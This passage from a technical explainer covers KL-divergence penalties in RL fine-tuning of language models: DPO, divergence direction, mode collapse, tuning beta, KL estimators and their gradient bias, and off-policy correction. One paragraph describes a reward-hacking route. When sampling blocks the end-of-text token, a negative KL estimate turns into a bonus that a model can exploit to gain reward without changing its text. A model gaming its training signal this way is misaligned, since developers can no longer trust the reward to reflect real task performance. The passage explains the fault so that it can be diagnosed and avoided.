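*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. In the example, the prior odds of C against A are 1 to 14. At β = 1, the score difference of 3 multiplies these odds by e³ ≈ 20, giving about 1.4 to 1, which matches the 0.42 and 0.29 in the table. Halving β multiplies the odds by about 20 again, as a second, independent piece of equally strong evidence would.

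The reading is literal if the score is the log-probability of some event. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a score equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. With that score and β = 1, π* is the reference model's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive. An ordinary reward model's score doesn't correspond to the log-probability of such an event, so the reading is closer to an analogy in that case.

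Describing the penalty in terms of a target distribution separates two ways of failing. The target may be wrong, or training may not reach it. A better optimiser helps only with the second problem and makes the first worse. A program can also approximate the target without any training, by sampling responses from the reference model and discarding unsuitable ones.

Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for language models. Without a penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the evaluator is perfect, and nobody wants a model that can write only one text. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises reward. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the recent recipes for reasoning and tool use that Lambert lists, which omit the penalty. Korbak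 and colleagues also concede that their account gives little guidance on choosing β.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method from 2023, starts from the same formula and solves it for the score: r(x, y) = β log[ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so the unknown Z(x) cancels. Replacing π* with the active model gives the loss −log σ( β · [log-ratio of the preferred response − log-ratio of the rejected one] ), which DPO minimises directly on a dataset of human choices. In the example at β = 1, the optimal log-ratios of C and B are 2.13 and 0.13, and they differ by 2, as the scores do. DPO therefore needs no rollouts, separate reward model or critic, but it still needs the reference model's log-probability for both responses in every pair. Because it never samples from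 the active model, it learns only about responses already in the dataset.

### The direction of the divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric. The reverse KL, KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), averages over text that the active model writes, so it penalises the active model for writing text to which the reference model assigns low probability. It penalises omissions only lightly. A model that always writes B has a reverse KL of log 4 = 1.39, although it has dropped A and C. The forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), averages over the reference model's text and is infinite for this model. If a model instead gives probability 0.10 to a response that the reference model never writes, and multiplies the reference probabilities of all other responses by 0.90, its forward KL is only 0.11 but its reverse KL is infinite. *MaD-RL* (2026) states the conditions for both infinities and smooths its target distribution slightly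 to avoid them. For RLHF, the reverse direction fits the aim of avoiding text on which the evaluator is unreliable, and the program can estimate it from rollouts it already has.

The usual summary is that minimising the reverse KL is "mode-seeking", concentrating on a few likely responses, and minimising the forward KL is "mass-covering". GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that this holds when the model is too simple to match its target, for example when a single bell curve has to fit two peaks. A flexible model can match both peaks by minimising either divergence. Furthermore, changing the direction of the penalty changes the target itself. With a forward-KL penalty, the optimum is

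π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest score, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. (This assumes that the reference model can write a response with the highest score. If only responses outside its reach score that high, the forward-KL optimum can include them, which the reverse-KL optimum never does.) In the three-response example at β = 1, the forward-KL optimum is 0.23, 0.12 and 0.65, which is more concentrated on C than the reverse-KL optimum. At β = 0.5 it is 0.12, 0.06 and 0.82, which is less concentrated. Neither direction guarantees variety.

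### Does the objective itself reduce diversity?

Researchers have often found that models write less varied responses after reinforcement learning. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this is what the objective asks for, even with perfect optimisation. Their argument compares two responses in the optimum, where Z cancels:

log[ π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ] = log[ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

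If the reference model assigns two responses the same probability, a score difference of 0.1 at β = 0.001, reportedly a common setting, makes the higher-scoring response about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. A reward model rarely gives two good answers the same score, so one of them usually gets nearly all of their combined probability. If the scores are equal, as with a verifier that gives every correct answer 1, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model at every β, so lowering β does not make a correct but unusual solution more probable relative to other correct ones.

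Two responses that differ in both score and reference probability are equally probable only when β equals the difference in their scores divided by the difference in their reference log-probabilities. For A and B in the example, this value is 1 / 1.03 = 0.97, so they are almost equally probable at β = 1. GX-Chen and colleagues predicted such a crossover at β = 0.132 in a simulation with 100 possible outputs, and the trained model's preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

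*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* uses the same formula to reach the opposite conclusion, that the model can't collapse, because the optimum gives every response some probability if the reference model does. This is mathematically correct, but a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will practically never be sampled. GX-Chen and colleagues use a more practical criterion, that all high-scoring responses should have high probability. But their criterion is also strict. When correct answers have equal scores, the optimum preserves whatever variety the reference model had among them, and GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure if the reference model strongly preferred one. "Designed to collapse" fits well when scores are unequal and β is small. For equal scores, it would be more accurate to say that the objective doesn't repair a lack of variety.

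Their experiment with equal scores shows more collapse than this theory explains. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output a random choice of 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either. Across several seeds and values of β from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number. Most settled on 1, which the untrained model preferred. The optimum would have kept the untrained model's ratio of 1s to 2s, and it can't account for the runs that settled on 2. Sampling noise is a likely explanation. When both answers score the same, only the penalty pulls the ratio back after a chance shift, and that pull is weak at such small β.

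*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising expected reward and describes the KL penalty as a counterforce that needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that rare successes count for more.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the scores instead. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), counts responses above a quality threshold as good and picks the one with the highest probability under the reference model, z. It then gives each good response y the score r(z) + β log[ π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) ], which makes all good responses equally probable in the optimum. If B and C count as good in the example, C's score at β = 1 becomes 1 + log 5 = 2.61 and the optimum is 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. The optimum no longer favors C over B, so the threshold has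 to be set high enough that quality differences above it don't matter.

In the number task, many MARA runs produced 1 and 2 almost equally often. The evidence from open-ended chat prompts is weaker. The untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model gave 4.01 distinct kinds of answer on average, ordinary RLOO 3.88, and MARA 4.14 with a reverse KL and 4.62 with a forward KL, each with a standard error of about 0.25. By this count, ordinary training had caused little measurable collapse. It did lower a measure of difference in meaning from 0.220 to 0.192, and MARA didn't restore it.

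*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) takes a different view of the divergence's role. It studies a loss of variety in which training on verifiable tasks improves a model's first attempt but lowers its chance of solving a problem within several attempts, and it argues that replacing the reverse KL is a neglected remedy. This is compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' mathematics, which describes the end point of training. Real runs stop earlier, and the direction of the penalty may matter before the end point is reached. The higher MARA results with a forward KL are consistent with this, though the difference is within the noise.

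### Choosing β

A value of β means little without the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues therefore rescaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's text. They still used a larger β for summarising news articles (0.1) than for summarising Reddit posts (0.03).

They also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, which made the runs hard to compare. For some experiments, they fixed the divergence instead and let a controller adjust β after each batch:

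e = clip( (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

The target was 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for positive sentiment (a nat is the unit of divergence with natural logarithms). Over continuations of 24 tokens, 10 nats is 0.42 per token, so a sampled token was typically about 1.5 times as probable under the active model as under the reference model. With a target of 6 and a measured divergence of 9, the controller clips the relative error from 0.5 to 0.2 and raises β by 2%. At that rate, β doubles in 35 batches. If the divergence is 5.4, the controller lowers β by 1%. The controller thus loosens the penalty when the active model is too close to the reference, moving the divergence up toward the target as well as down.

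A large evaluator mistake affects the model more when β is fixed than when the divergence is fixed. If the evaluator scores C at 30 instead of 3, the optimal model at β = 1 writes C almost every time. With a target divergence of 0.68 nats, the value at β = 1 in the table, the controller would raise β until C's probability was about 0.45, and a score of 300 would barely change that probability. The drawback is that fixing the divergence limits the effect of a correct high score just as much.

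Schulman and colleagues' original PPO paper had already included a version that doubled or halved the coefficient of its penalty on divergence from the old policy. According to Lambert, runs that keep the penalty have since returned to a small fixed β. Hugging Face removed the controller from TRL in a rewrite after version 0.11.4, and the open-instruct training code uses a fixed β of 0.05.

Trying several values of β normally means training several models, but the formula lets us calculate the optimum for one β from the optimum for another. If π* is the optimum at β, the optimum at β/λ is proportional to π_ref · (π*/π_ref)^λ. For example, squaring the ratios in the β = 1 row of the table and rescaling gives the β = 0.5 row. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses this relation to estimate from the current model how each training pair would look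 at a slightly higher or lower β, and then sets β separately for each pair. The estimate takes almost no extra computation because DPO already computes the reference log-probabilities, but it is approximate because it treats a partly trained model as the optimum.

### More than one reference model

A developer may want to stay close to two models at once, for example a general assistant and a version trained for safety. With a separate penalty for each, the derivation goes through as before, and the optimum is

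π*(y) ∝ π₁(y)^(β₁/(β₁+β₂)) · π₂(y)^(β₂/(β₁+β₂)) · exp( r(y) / (β₁+β₂) )

The two reference models combine as a weighted geometric mean, and their penalty coefficients add. An entropy bonus is the special case in which the second reference model gives every response the same probability. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for a KL penalty plus an entropy bonus, and it has this form.

In a geometric mean, a response gets a low probability if either model gives it a probability close to zero. Suppose a safety-trained model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.600, 0.399 and 0.001, and both coefficients are 0.5. The optimum is 0.39, 0.52 and 0.09. C has fallen from 0.42 to 0.09 although its score and the total penalty strength are unchanged, and it would be zero if the safety-trained model never wrote it. Averaging the two models' probabilities into a single reference model would have left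 C at 0.25. The geometric mean also lowers the probability of good responses that only one of the models can write, so adding a specialist as a second reference model doesn't give the active model the specialist's abilities. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) studies this setting for penalties in both directions. Each additional reference model also needs its own forward pass over every response.

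## Estimating the divergence from sampled text

The penalty contains KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), the average log-ratio over every response the active model could write. Calculating it exactly requires the probability of each possible response under both models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁴⁹ possible responses of 53 tokens, the length in Huang and colleagues' summarisation runs. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) notes that the set of all possible texts is infinite, and that the exact calculation is hard even for some language models much simpler than neural networks. Programs therefore estimate the divergence from the responses they have already sampled for training.

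### Three estimators

Most training code uses one of three formulas that Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared in a short note on his website. Each turns one sample y from the active model into an estimate. With r = π_ref(y) / π_θ(y), they are

k1 = −log r

k2 = (log r)² / 2

k3 = r − 1 − log r

k1 is the log-ratio itself. Its average equals the divergence by definition, but single values are often negative, although a divergence never is. k2 is never negative, and it grows when the two models disagree in either direction. k3 adds r − 1 to k1. Over the active model's own samples r averages 1, so this addition leaves the average unchanged. It also tends to be high where k1 is low, so the sum varies less than k1 alone. Statisticians call such an addition a control variate. Because log r is never greater than r − 1, k3 is never negative either.

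Suppose only two tokens are possible at some position. The active model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the reference model gives them 0.25 and 0.75. The true divergence is 0.5 · log(0.5/0.25) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.75) = 0.144.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| k1 | 0.693 | −0.405 | 0.144 | 0.549 |
| k2 | 0.240 | 0.082 | 0.161 | 0.079 |
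| k3 | 0.193 | 0.095 | 0.144 | 0.049 |

k1 and k3 are unbiased, meaning that their averages are correct, while k2 is 12% too high. A single k1 value has a standard deviation almost four times the divergence itself.

Schulman tested the formulas on pairs of normal distributions with ten million samples. When the true divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the divergence, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3. An estimate within about 10% of the true value would therefore need some 40,000 samples with k1 but only 200 with k3. The bias of k2 was just 0.2%, because its average and the KL divergence have the same quadratic approximation when two distributions are close. At a divergence of 0.5, the bias of k2 rose to 25%, and k1 was only slightly noisier than the others. Schulman concluded that k3 looked strictly better than k2.

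Amini and colleagues show that k3 can have a higher variance than k1, and that its variance can even be unbounded. This happens when the active model almost never produces something that the reference model still produces often. For example, if the active model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.001 and 0.999 and the reference model gives both 0.5, k3 is 0.19 for 999 samples in a thousand and 493 for the remaining one. Its average is still correct, at 0.685, but its standard deviation is 15.6, compared with 0.22 for k1.

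Amini and colleagues propose calculating the divergence exactly at each position. A program can't sum over all responses, but it can sum over all tokens that might come next in a response it has sampled:

Σᵥ π_θ(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) · log[ π_θ(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

In both two-token examples, this gives the correct divergence every time. For a whole response, the estimate varies only with which earlier tokens the model sampled. It is unbiased, and its variance is never higher than that of k1. When Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, a gradient based on the same idea made runs more consistent and more often gave the best reward for a given divergence. They say it adds no computation, because both models calculate all these probabilities anyway. But the program has to handle whole distributions, which for 512 responses of 53 tokens means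 about 1.4 billion numbers from each model instead of 27,000.

### When the estimate stays negative

A k1 estimate can be negative by chance. In the first two-token example, the average of ten samples is below zero in 17% of cases, and the average of a hundred samples in about 0.3%. A training batch contains thousands of tokens, so an estimate that stays negative from batch to batch usually means something is wrong with the sampling.

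The average of k1 equals the divergence only if the tokens are sampled from the same distribution whose probabilities the formula uses. Generation software often changes that distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and a minimum length blocks the end-of-text token until the response is long enough. If the training program computes log-probabilities without accounting for these changes, the estimate is wrong.

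Suppose token 1 in the first example is the end-of-text token and a minimum length blocks it. The sampler then produces token 2 every time, k1 is always −0.405, and at β = 0.1 the penalty adds 0.04 to the reward for each token. If the active model raises the blocked token's probability to 0.9, the log-ratio of token 2 drops to log(0.10/0.75) = −2.01 and the bonus rises to 0.20 per token. Over 50 tokens, this adds 10 points of reward without changing the text. Top-k sampling can have a similar effect. With k = 1 and active probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, the sampler again produces only token 2, which the reference model considers more probable than the active model does, so k1 is again negative.

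Hugging Face warns in its training FAQ that a model may find this fault easier to exploit than the actual task. (The FAQ describes the exploit for a minimum length as giving the end-of-text token a very low probability. That would make the other tokens' log-ratios positive, so the probability has to be high.) It recommends sampling from the model's unaltered distribution:

```
min_length = -1      # never block the end-of-text token
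top_k      = 0.0     # no top-k sampling
top_p      = 1.0     # no top-p sampling
do_sample  = True    # draw at random
```

If the estimate turns negative under other settings, the FAQ suggests going back to these and checking whether the problem persists.

Switching to k3 prevents the penalty from turning into a reward, but the estimate is still wrong. With token 1 blocked, k3 is 0.095 at first and 4.49 after the active model has shifted its probability. According to PyTorch's documentation for its k3 function, the result no longer estimates the KL divergence in either direction when the tokens come from any distribution other than the active model's. With k1, the engineer can at least see from a negative value that something is wrong. Some recent recipes do restrict sampling. Lite PPO, listed in Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, uses a top-k of 100 and a top-p of 0.99, but its β is zero, so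 there is no penalty to distort.

### An unbiased estimate with a biased gradient

Training needs the gradient of the divergence as well as its value. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that differentiating an unbiased estimate doesn't generally give an unbiased gradient. A small change of weights affects the average of an estimate k in two ways: it changes the value of k for each response, and it changes how often the model writes each response. The full gradient has a term for each:

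∇ E[k] = E[ ∇k ] + E[ k · ∇ log π_θ ]

If a program adds k to the loss and differentiates, as GRPO does, it computes only the E[∇k] term of the gradient, because automatic differentiation can't pass through the random draw of tokens. If it subtracts k from the reward, as PPO and RLOO do, it computes only the other term, E[k · ∇ log π_θ]. Whether the missing term matters depends on the estimator.

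The gradient of k1 is ∇ log π_θ, which averages to zero over the model's own samples. In the loss, k1 therefore adds noise and does not pull the model toward the reference model. In the reward, it supplies the whole KL gradient. Differentiating k3 gives (1 − r) · ∇ log π_θ, which averages to the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), instead of the reverse KL in the objective. (Tang and Munos call this forward direction "reverse KL".) Differentiating k2 gives the log-ratio times ∇ log π_θ, exactly what k1 gives in the reward, so k2's gradient is unbiased even though k2 is the only one of the three that gives a biased estimate of the KL.

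To illustrate these differences with the two-token example, let a single weight z control the active model's choice, so that raising z makes token 1 more probable. When the two tokens are equally probable, ∇ log π_θ is 0.5 for token 1 and −0.5 for token 2. A positive average in the table means the penalty lowers the probability of token 1 toward the reference model's 0.25.

| Penalty | Gradient if token 1 is sampled | Gradient if token 2 is sampled | Average |
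|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.347 | 0.203 | 0.275 (correct) |
| k1 in the loss | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.347 | 0.203 | 0.275 (correct) |
| k3 in the reward | 0.097 | −0.047 | 0.025 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The two models are close here, so the two directions of the divergence are similar and using k3 in the loss is nearly correct. When k3 is used in the reward instead, it has less than a tenth of the correct strength.

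When the models are far apart, using k3 in the reward can push the active model in the wrong direction. In the example where the active model gives token 1 a probability of 0.001 and the reference model gives it 0.5, the penalty should make token 1 more probable. But k3 is 493 when the model samples token 1, and subtracting that from the reward teaches the model to avoid the token it should produce more often. When k3 is used in the loss, its gradient points in the right direction but is on average about 70 times as large as the correct gradient, and nearly all of it comes from the one sample in a thousand that is token 1.

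Tang and Munos stress that the pull from k3 in the loss is an accident, and they consider the k3 loss a bug. The control variate r − 1 was added only to reduce noise, but it supplies the entire regularisation. Multiplying it by any constant λ leaves the average estimate unchanged but multiplies the pull by λ. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the direction of the divergence as a design choice and derives a matching loss for each direction. The forward KL is a legitimate penalty, but someone who uses it with a β chosen from the reverse-KL formula will not get the model that formula predicts. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) proposes an estimator, K5, that has the correct average and the correct gradient for the forward KL. Its gradient for each sample is identical to that of k3, and only the reported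 value differs, averaging 0.131 instead of 0.144 in the two-token example.

### The effect on later tokens

Even with the right formula at every token, a loss that sums separate token penalties omits part of the gradient. An early token influences what the model writes next, and so how far it diverges from the reference model later on. The correct gradient multiplies each token's ∇ log π_θ by the log-ratios of that token and all later ones:

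Σₜ ( Σₛ₌ₜ … T log-ratioₛ ) · ∇ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The three-token response worked through earlier had log-ratios of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. A token-level loss with k2 multiplies the three gradients by these numbers, whereas the formula above uses 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1. The models differed little on the first token, but it led to a position where they disagreed more, and only the full gradient accounts for this effect. GRPO's penalty omits it. PPO includes it when it subtracts k1 from the reward, because its advantages count all the reward still to come.

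Using k3 in a token-level loss gives a result that resembles a forward KL. However, a forward KL averages over text from the reference model, and here the preceding tokens come from the active model. Tang and Munos conclude that this combination isn't even a partial gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses.

### How much the error matters in practice

Tang and Munos first tested the gradients on a problem with 100 possible outputs, where they could compute the exact answer, and repeated every test 100 times. When they used the gradients only to reduce the divergence, the correct gradient reduced it, k3 in the loss reduced it more slowly, and k1 in the loss let it grow as the weights drifted at random. They then added a reward and measured the distance to the optimum of the penalised objective. The correct gradient moved toward this optimum and got closer with more samples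 per step. Neither k1 nor k3 in the loss got closer to the optimum than where it started, and k3 converged on the forward-KL optimum instead.

In experiments with language models, the results depended on how far apart the active and reference models were. In the first experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition questions, with a reward for matching the known answer. At β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient reached about the same training reward at any given divergence. Only k1 in the loss did worse, as expected for a penalty with no effect. The second experiment began with two very different models, an 8-billion-parameter active model and a 70-billion-parameter reference model, and trained only to reduce the divergence between them. k3 in the loss made little progress, the correct token-level gradient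 reduced the divergence steadily, and versions that included the effect on later tokens reduced it faster.

*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports a more severe version of these problems. It studies models that fill in a text over several passes instead of writing from left to right, and it estimates one ratio for each whole response. With k1 in the loss, the estimated divergence fell far below zero and the gradients kept growing. k3 caused sudden gradient spikes, while k2 stayed stable. The spikes occur because k3 takes the exponential of a log-ratio summed over the whole response. If 100 tokens each have a log-ratio of −0.1, then r = e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

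### Reward or loss: the experiments of Shah and colleagues

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They tested k1 and k3, each in the reward and in the loss, on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained both models on MATH using RLOO, with a batch size of 256 and five responses per prompt, always sampled from the current weights. They ran each combination at β = 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They then evaluated the trained models on two other sets of mathematics problems and, outside the training domain, on multiple-choice questions in college physics, chemistry and biology, averaging the results over three seeds.

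| Penalty | Gradient | Training on current samples | Training on old samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Unbiased | Stable | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable at several values of β | Unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β | Unstable |
| k3 in the loss | Biased | Stable | Stable |

The "gradient" column applies only to current samples. With old samples, all four are biased.

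In principle, k1 in the loss should behave like training without a penalty. For Qwen it did at β = 0.05, but training became unstable at β = 1. (A figure caption in the paper lists β = 0.1 as unstable, but the text lists it as stable.) For Llama, only β = 0.1 was stable. Shah and colleagues suggest that noise from a term that averages zero causes the instability. The term averages zero only at the weights that produced the samples, which is a further problem when a program makes several updates from one batch. After the first update, lowering the k1 loss means making the batch's tokens less probable, which pushes the active model away from the old policy. Shah and colleagues did find k1 in the loss more unstable when they split each batch of 1,024 into smaller ones of 256.

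Of the two stable versions, k1 in the reward scored higher on every evaluation. For Qwen at β = 0.05, its accuracy was on average 6.21% higher than that of k3 in the loss on mathematics and 19.06% higher on the science questions. These are relative gains, so an increase from 40% to 47.6% correct counts as 19%. For Llama, the gain was larger on mathematics (15.94%) than on science (3.65%). The results support a general advantage for k1 in the reward, but not the paper's suggestion that an unbiased gradient helps particularly outside the training domain.

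A further test added the penalty to both the reward and the loss. This supplies both terms of the gradient, so the gradient estimate is unbiased with either estimator (in the two-token example, 0.25 + 0.025 = 0.275 for k3). Over 150 steps with Qwen at β = 0.1, using k1 or k3 in both places performed about as well as using k1 in the reward alone, and all three beat k3 in the loss alone. The gain is therefore probably not specific to k1.

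This result doesn't show that the bias itself does the harm, though. For both stable versions, a higher β meant lower accuracy, and in an additional test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training without any penalty did best. Anything that weakened the penalty would therefore have looked like an improvement. Shah and colleagues compared the versions at equal β, which may not make the penalties equally strong. They found that k3 in the loss kept the model closer to the reference model in forward KL. This fits the idea that k3 in the loss was the stronger penalty, but it isn't conclusive, because forward KL is the divergence that k3 in the loss reduces. Tang and Munos compared their versions at equal divergence and saw almost no difference, but they measured reward on the training problems, so their test can't rule out an advantage on new ones. Shah and colleagues say that their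 measurements don't explain the gap.

Shah and colleagues' asynchronous experiments give a stronger reason to keep a penalty. In asynchronous training, the sampler keeps generating while the trainer updates, so the rollouts come from older weights. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, using a variant of GRPO with β = 0.005. They set the asynchrony level, which limits how many updates old the sampling weights may be, to 5, 10 and 20. Training was unstable without a penalty, with k1 in the loss, and with k3 in the reward. It remained stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, over runs of up to 350 steps. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH at level 10, and k1 in the reward again beat k3 in the loss on every evaluation. The penalty had only lowered accuracy when the samples were current, but it could keep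 training stable when they were old, even though its gradient was no longer unbiased in any version.

These experiments all used models with four to eight billion parameters and scores from a verifier, so they provide no evidence about learned reward models, whose mistakes are the main reason for the penalty in RLHF. They also did not test k2. The main comparison used values of β 50 to 1,000 times the 0.001 typical of reasoning recipes, and the choice of estimator probably matters less at that lower value.

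### Current practice

PPO-based RLHF, as in Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al., subtracts k1 from the reward. GRPO introduced k3 in the loss, and many reasoning projects copied this choice. Schulman's note had discussed the estimators mainly as a way to measure divergence and didn't mention differentiating them.

Zhang and colleagues noticed another gap in GRPO's version. After the first update from a batch, the samples come from the old policy, so the average of k3 is no longer the divergence of the current model. They correct this by multiplying k3 by the importance ratio of each token. If the program also differentiates the ratio, the correction restores the missing part of the gradient, even at the first update, when the ratio is exactly 1:

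∇(ratio · k3) = ratio · ( k3 · ∇ log π_θ + ∇k3 )

In the two-token example, the average is again 0.275. This gives a correct gradient for each token's own divergence but still leaves out the effect on later tokens. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes a different fix, which is to report the value of k3 and use the gradient of k2. That gradient is also biased on old samples, though generally less than those of k1 and k3.

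DeepSeek adopted the ratio-weighted k3 for its V3.2 model, and by August 2026 Hugging Face had made it the default for GRPO whenever β is above zero. Hugging Face's recipes for the DeepSeek-R1 and INTELLECT-2 models set β to 0.001. Its recipes for DAPO, GSPO and Dr. GRPO, three later variants of GRPO, set β to zero, so the choice of estimator has no effect. Shah and colleagues recommend using k1 in the reward by default and list the settings that select it in three other libraries, veRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL. Prime-RL, the library they used for their asynchronous runs, appears to have since dropped its KL loss.

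## Rollouts that do not come from the current model

The policy gradient is an average over responses that the active model generates with its current weights, but training loops rarely have such responses. The sampler often holds weights from several updates ago, and even when its weights are current, its software computes slightly different token probabilities from the trainer's. Either difference makes training off-policy and can make it collapse.

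In principle, the importance ratio corrects for this. If q is the distribution that produced the samples and p is the active model's distribution, weighting each sample by p/q turns an average over q into an average over p:

Σ q(y) · [ p(y) / q(y) ] · f(y) = Σ p(y) · f(y)

This holds for any quantity f, as long as q can produce everything that p can.

In the earlier two-token example, each token has a probability of 0.5 under the active model, and ∇ log p is 0.5 for token 1 and −0.5 for token 2. Token 1 has an advantage of 1 and token 2 an advantage of 0, so the correct average update is 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25. The table shows the average update when the tokens come from other samplers.

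| Sampler's probabilities | No correction | Importance ratio | Score centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Much of the error comes from a term researchers call the drift, which should be zero. If both tokens had an advantage of 1, neither would be better and the update should average zero. With the second sampler it averages 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, so training makes token 1 more probable only because the sampler produces it more often. The drift moves the active model toward the sampler where the expected advantage is positive and away from it where the expected advantage is negative. Subtracting a group's mean score doesn't remove the drift, because the advantages then average zero over the whole prompt but are still positive on average after a correct step and negative after a mistake.

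*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes the drift without a ratio. It takes each token's ∇ log p and subtracts the average of ∇ log p under the sampler. "Score" in the title is the statistical term for ∇ log p, not the evaluator's number. With the second sampler this average is 0.1, so token 1 contributes 0.6 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.24. The result is nearly right when the sampler is close to the active model and much too small when the sampler is far from it.

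The importance ratio gives the right average in every row, but with the third sampler, token 2 has a ratio of 5. Programs usually cap such ratios, often at 2. If both advantages are 1, the capped ratios give an average update of 0.15 instead of zero, so the cap brings back part of the drift.

A ratio for one token also does not correct for the preceding tokens, which the sampler generated too. An exact correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens, but such products soon become too large or too small to use. For example, if 100 tokens each have a ratio of 1.02, the product is 7.2.

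### Splitting the gap in two

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the effects of old weights and different software. The trainer computes each sampled token's probability a second time, using its own software but the sampler's weights. This gives π_old in the formula below, where q is the probability that the sampler itself computed:

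log π_θ(y) − log q(y) = [ log π_θ(y) − log π_old(y) ] + [ log π_old(y) − log q(y) ]

The first bracket is the policy lag and the second is the numerical discrepancy. The split is exact, because log π_old cancels.

Suppose a token has a log-probability of −1.0 under the current weights. The trainer's software computes −1.2 under the sampler's weights, and the sampler computed −1.3 when it drew the token. The lag is 0.2 and the discrepancy is 0.1. Exponentiating these gives ratios of 1.22 and 1.11, and their product, 1.35, is the full importance ratio.

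Many programs use only part of this ratio. What they correct depends on the denominator:

| Denominator | Ratio in the example | Includes policy lag | Includes numerical discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability computed by the sampler | 1.35 | Yes | Yes |
| Trainer's probability at the sampler's weights | 1.22 | Yes | No |
| Trainer's probability just before this batch's updates | 1.00 | No | No |

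The second and third denominators are the same when the loop alternates between sampling and training, but they differ when the sampler uses older weights than the trainer. If a program then recomputes the old log-probabilities just before training on a batch, PPO's clip does not account for this lag, because it limits only the changes made during that batch.

### Older weights and the speed they buy

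Any loop that makes several updates from one batch creates some lag between the model that generated the rollouts and the model being trained, and PPO's clipping was designed for this. Asynchronous systems such as AReaL and PipelineRL add more lag because their samplers keep generating rollouts during the updates, though they usually limit how many versions the sampler may fall behind.

Accepting this lag makes training faster. Suppose sampling a batch takes 60 seconds and training on it takes 40, each on its own processors. If the two steps run in turn, a cycle takes 100 seconds and one set of processors is always idle. Running them at the same time shortens the cycle to 60 seconds. This overlap can at most double the speed.

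Asynchrony also helps with uneven response lengths. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that one answer in a batch can take far longer than the rest, and a synchronous loop has to wait for it. GRPO still requires some waiting in an asynchronous system. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that GRPO can't compute a group's advantages until every response in the group is finished, so the ones that finish early grow stale. Less frequent weight transfers also make it easier to spread a run over several data centers.

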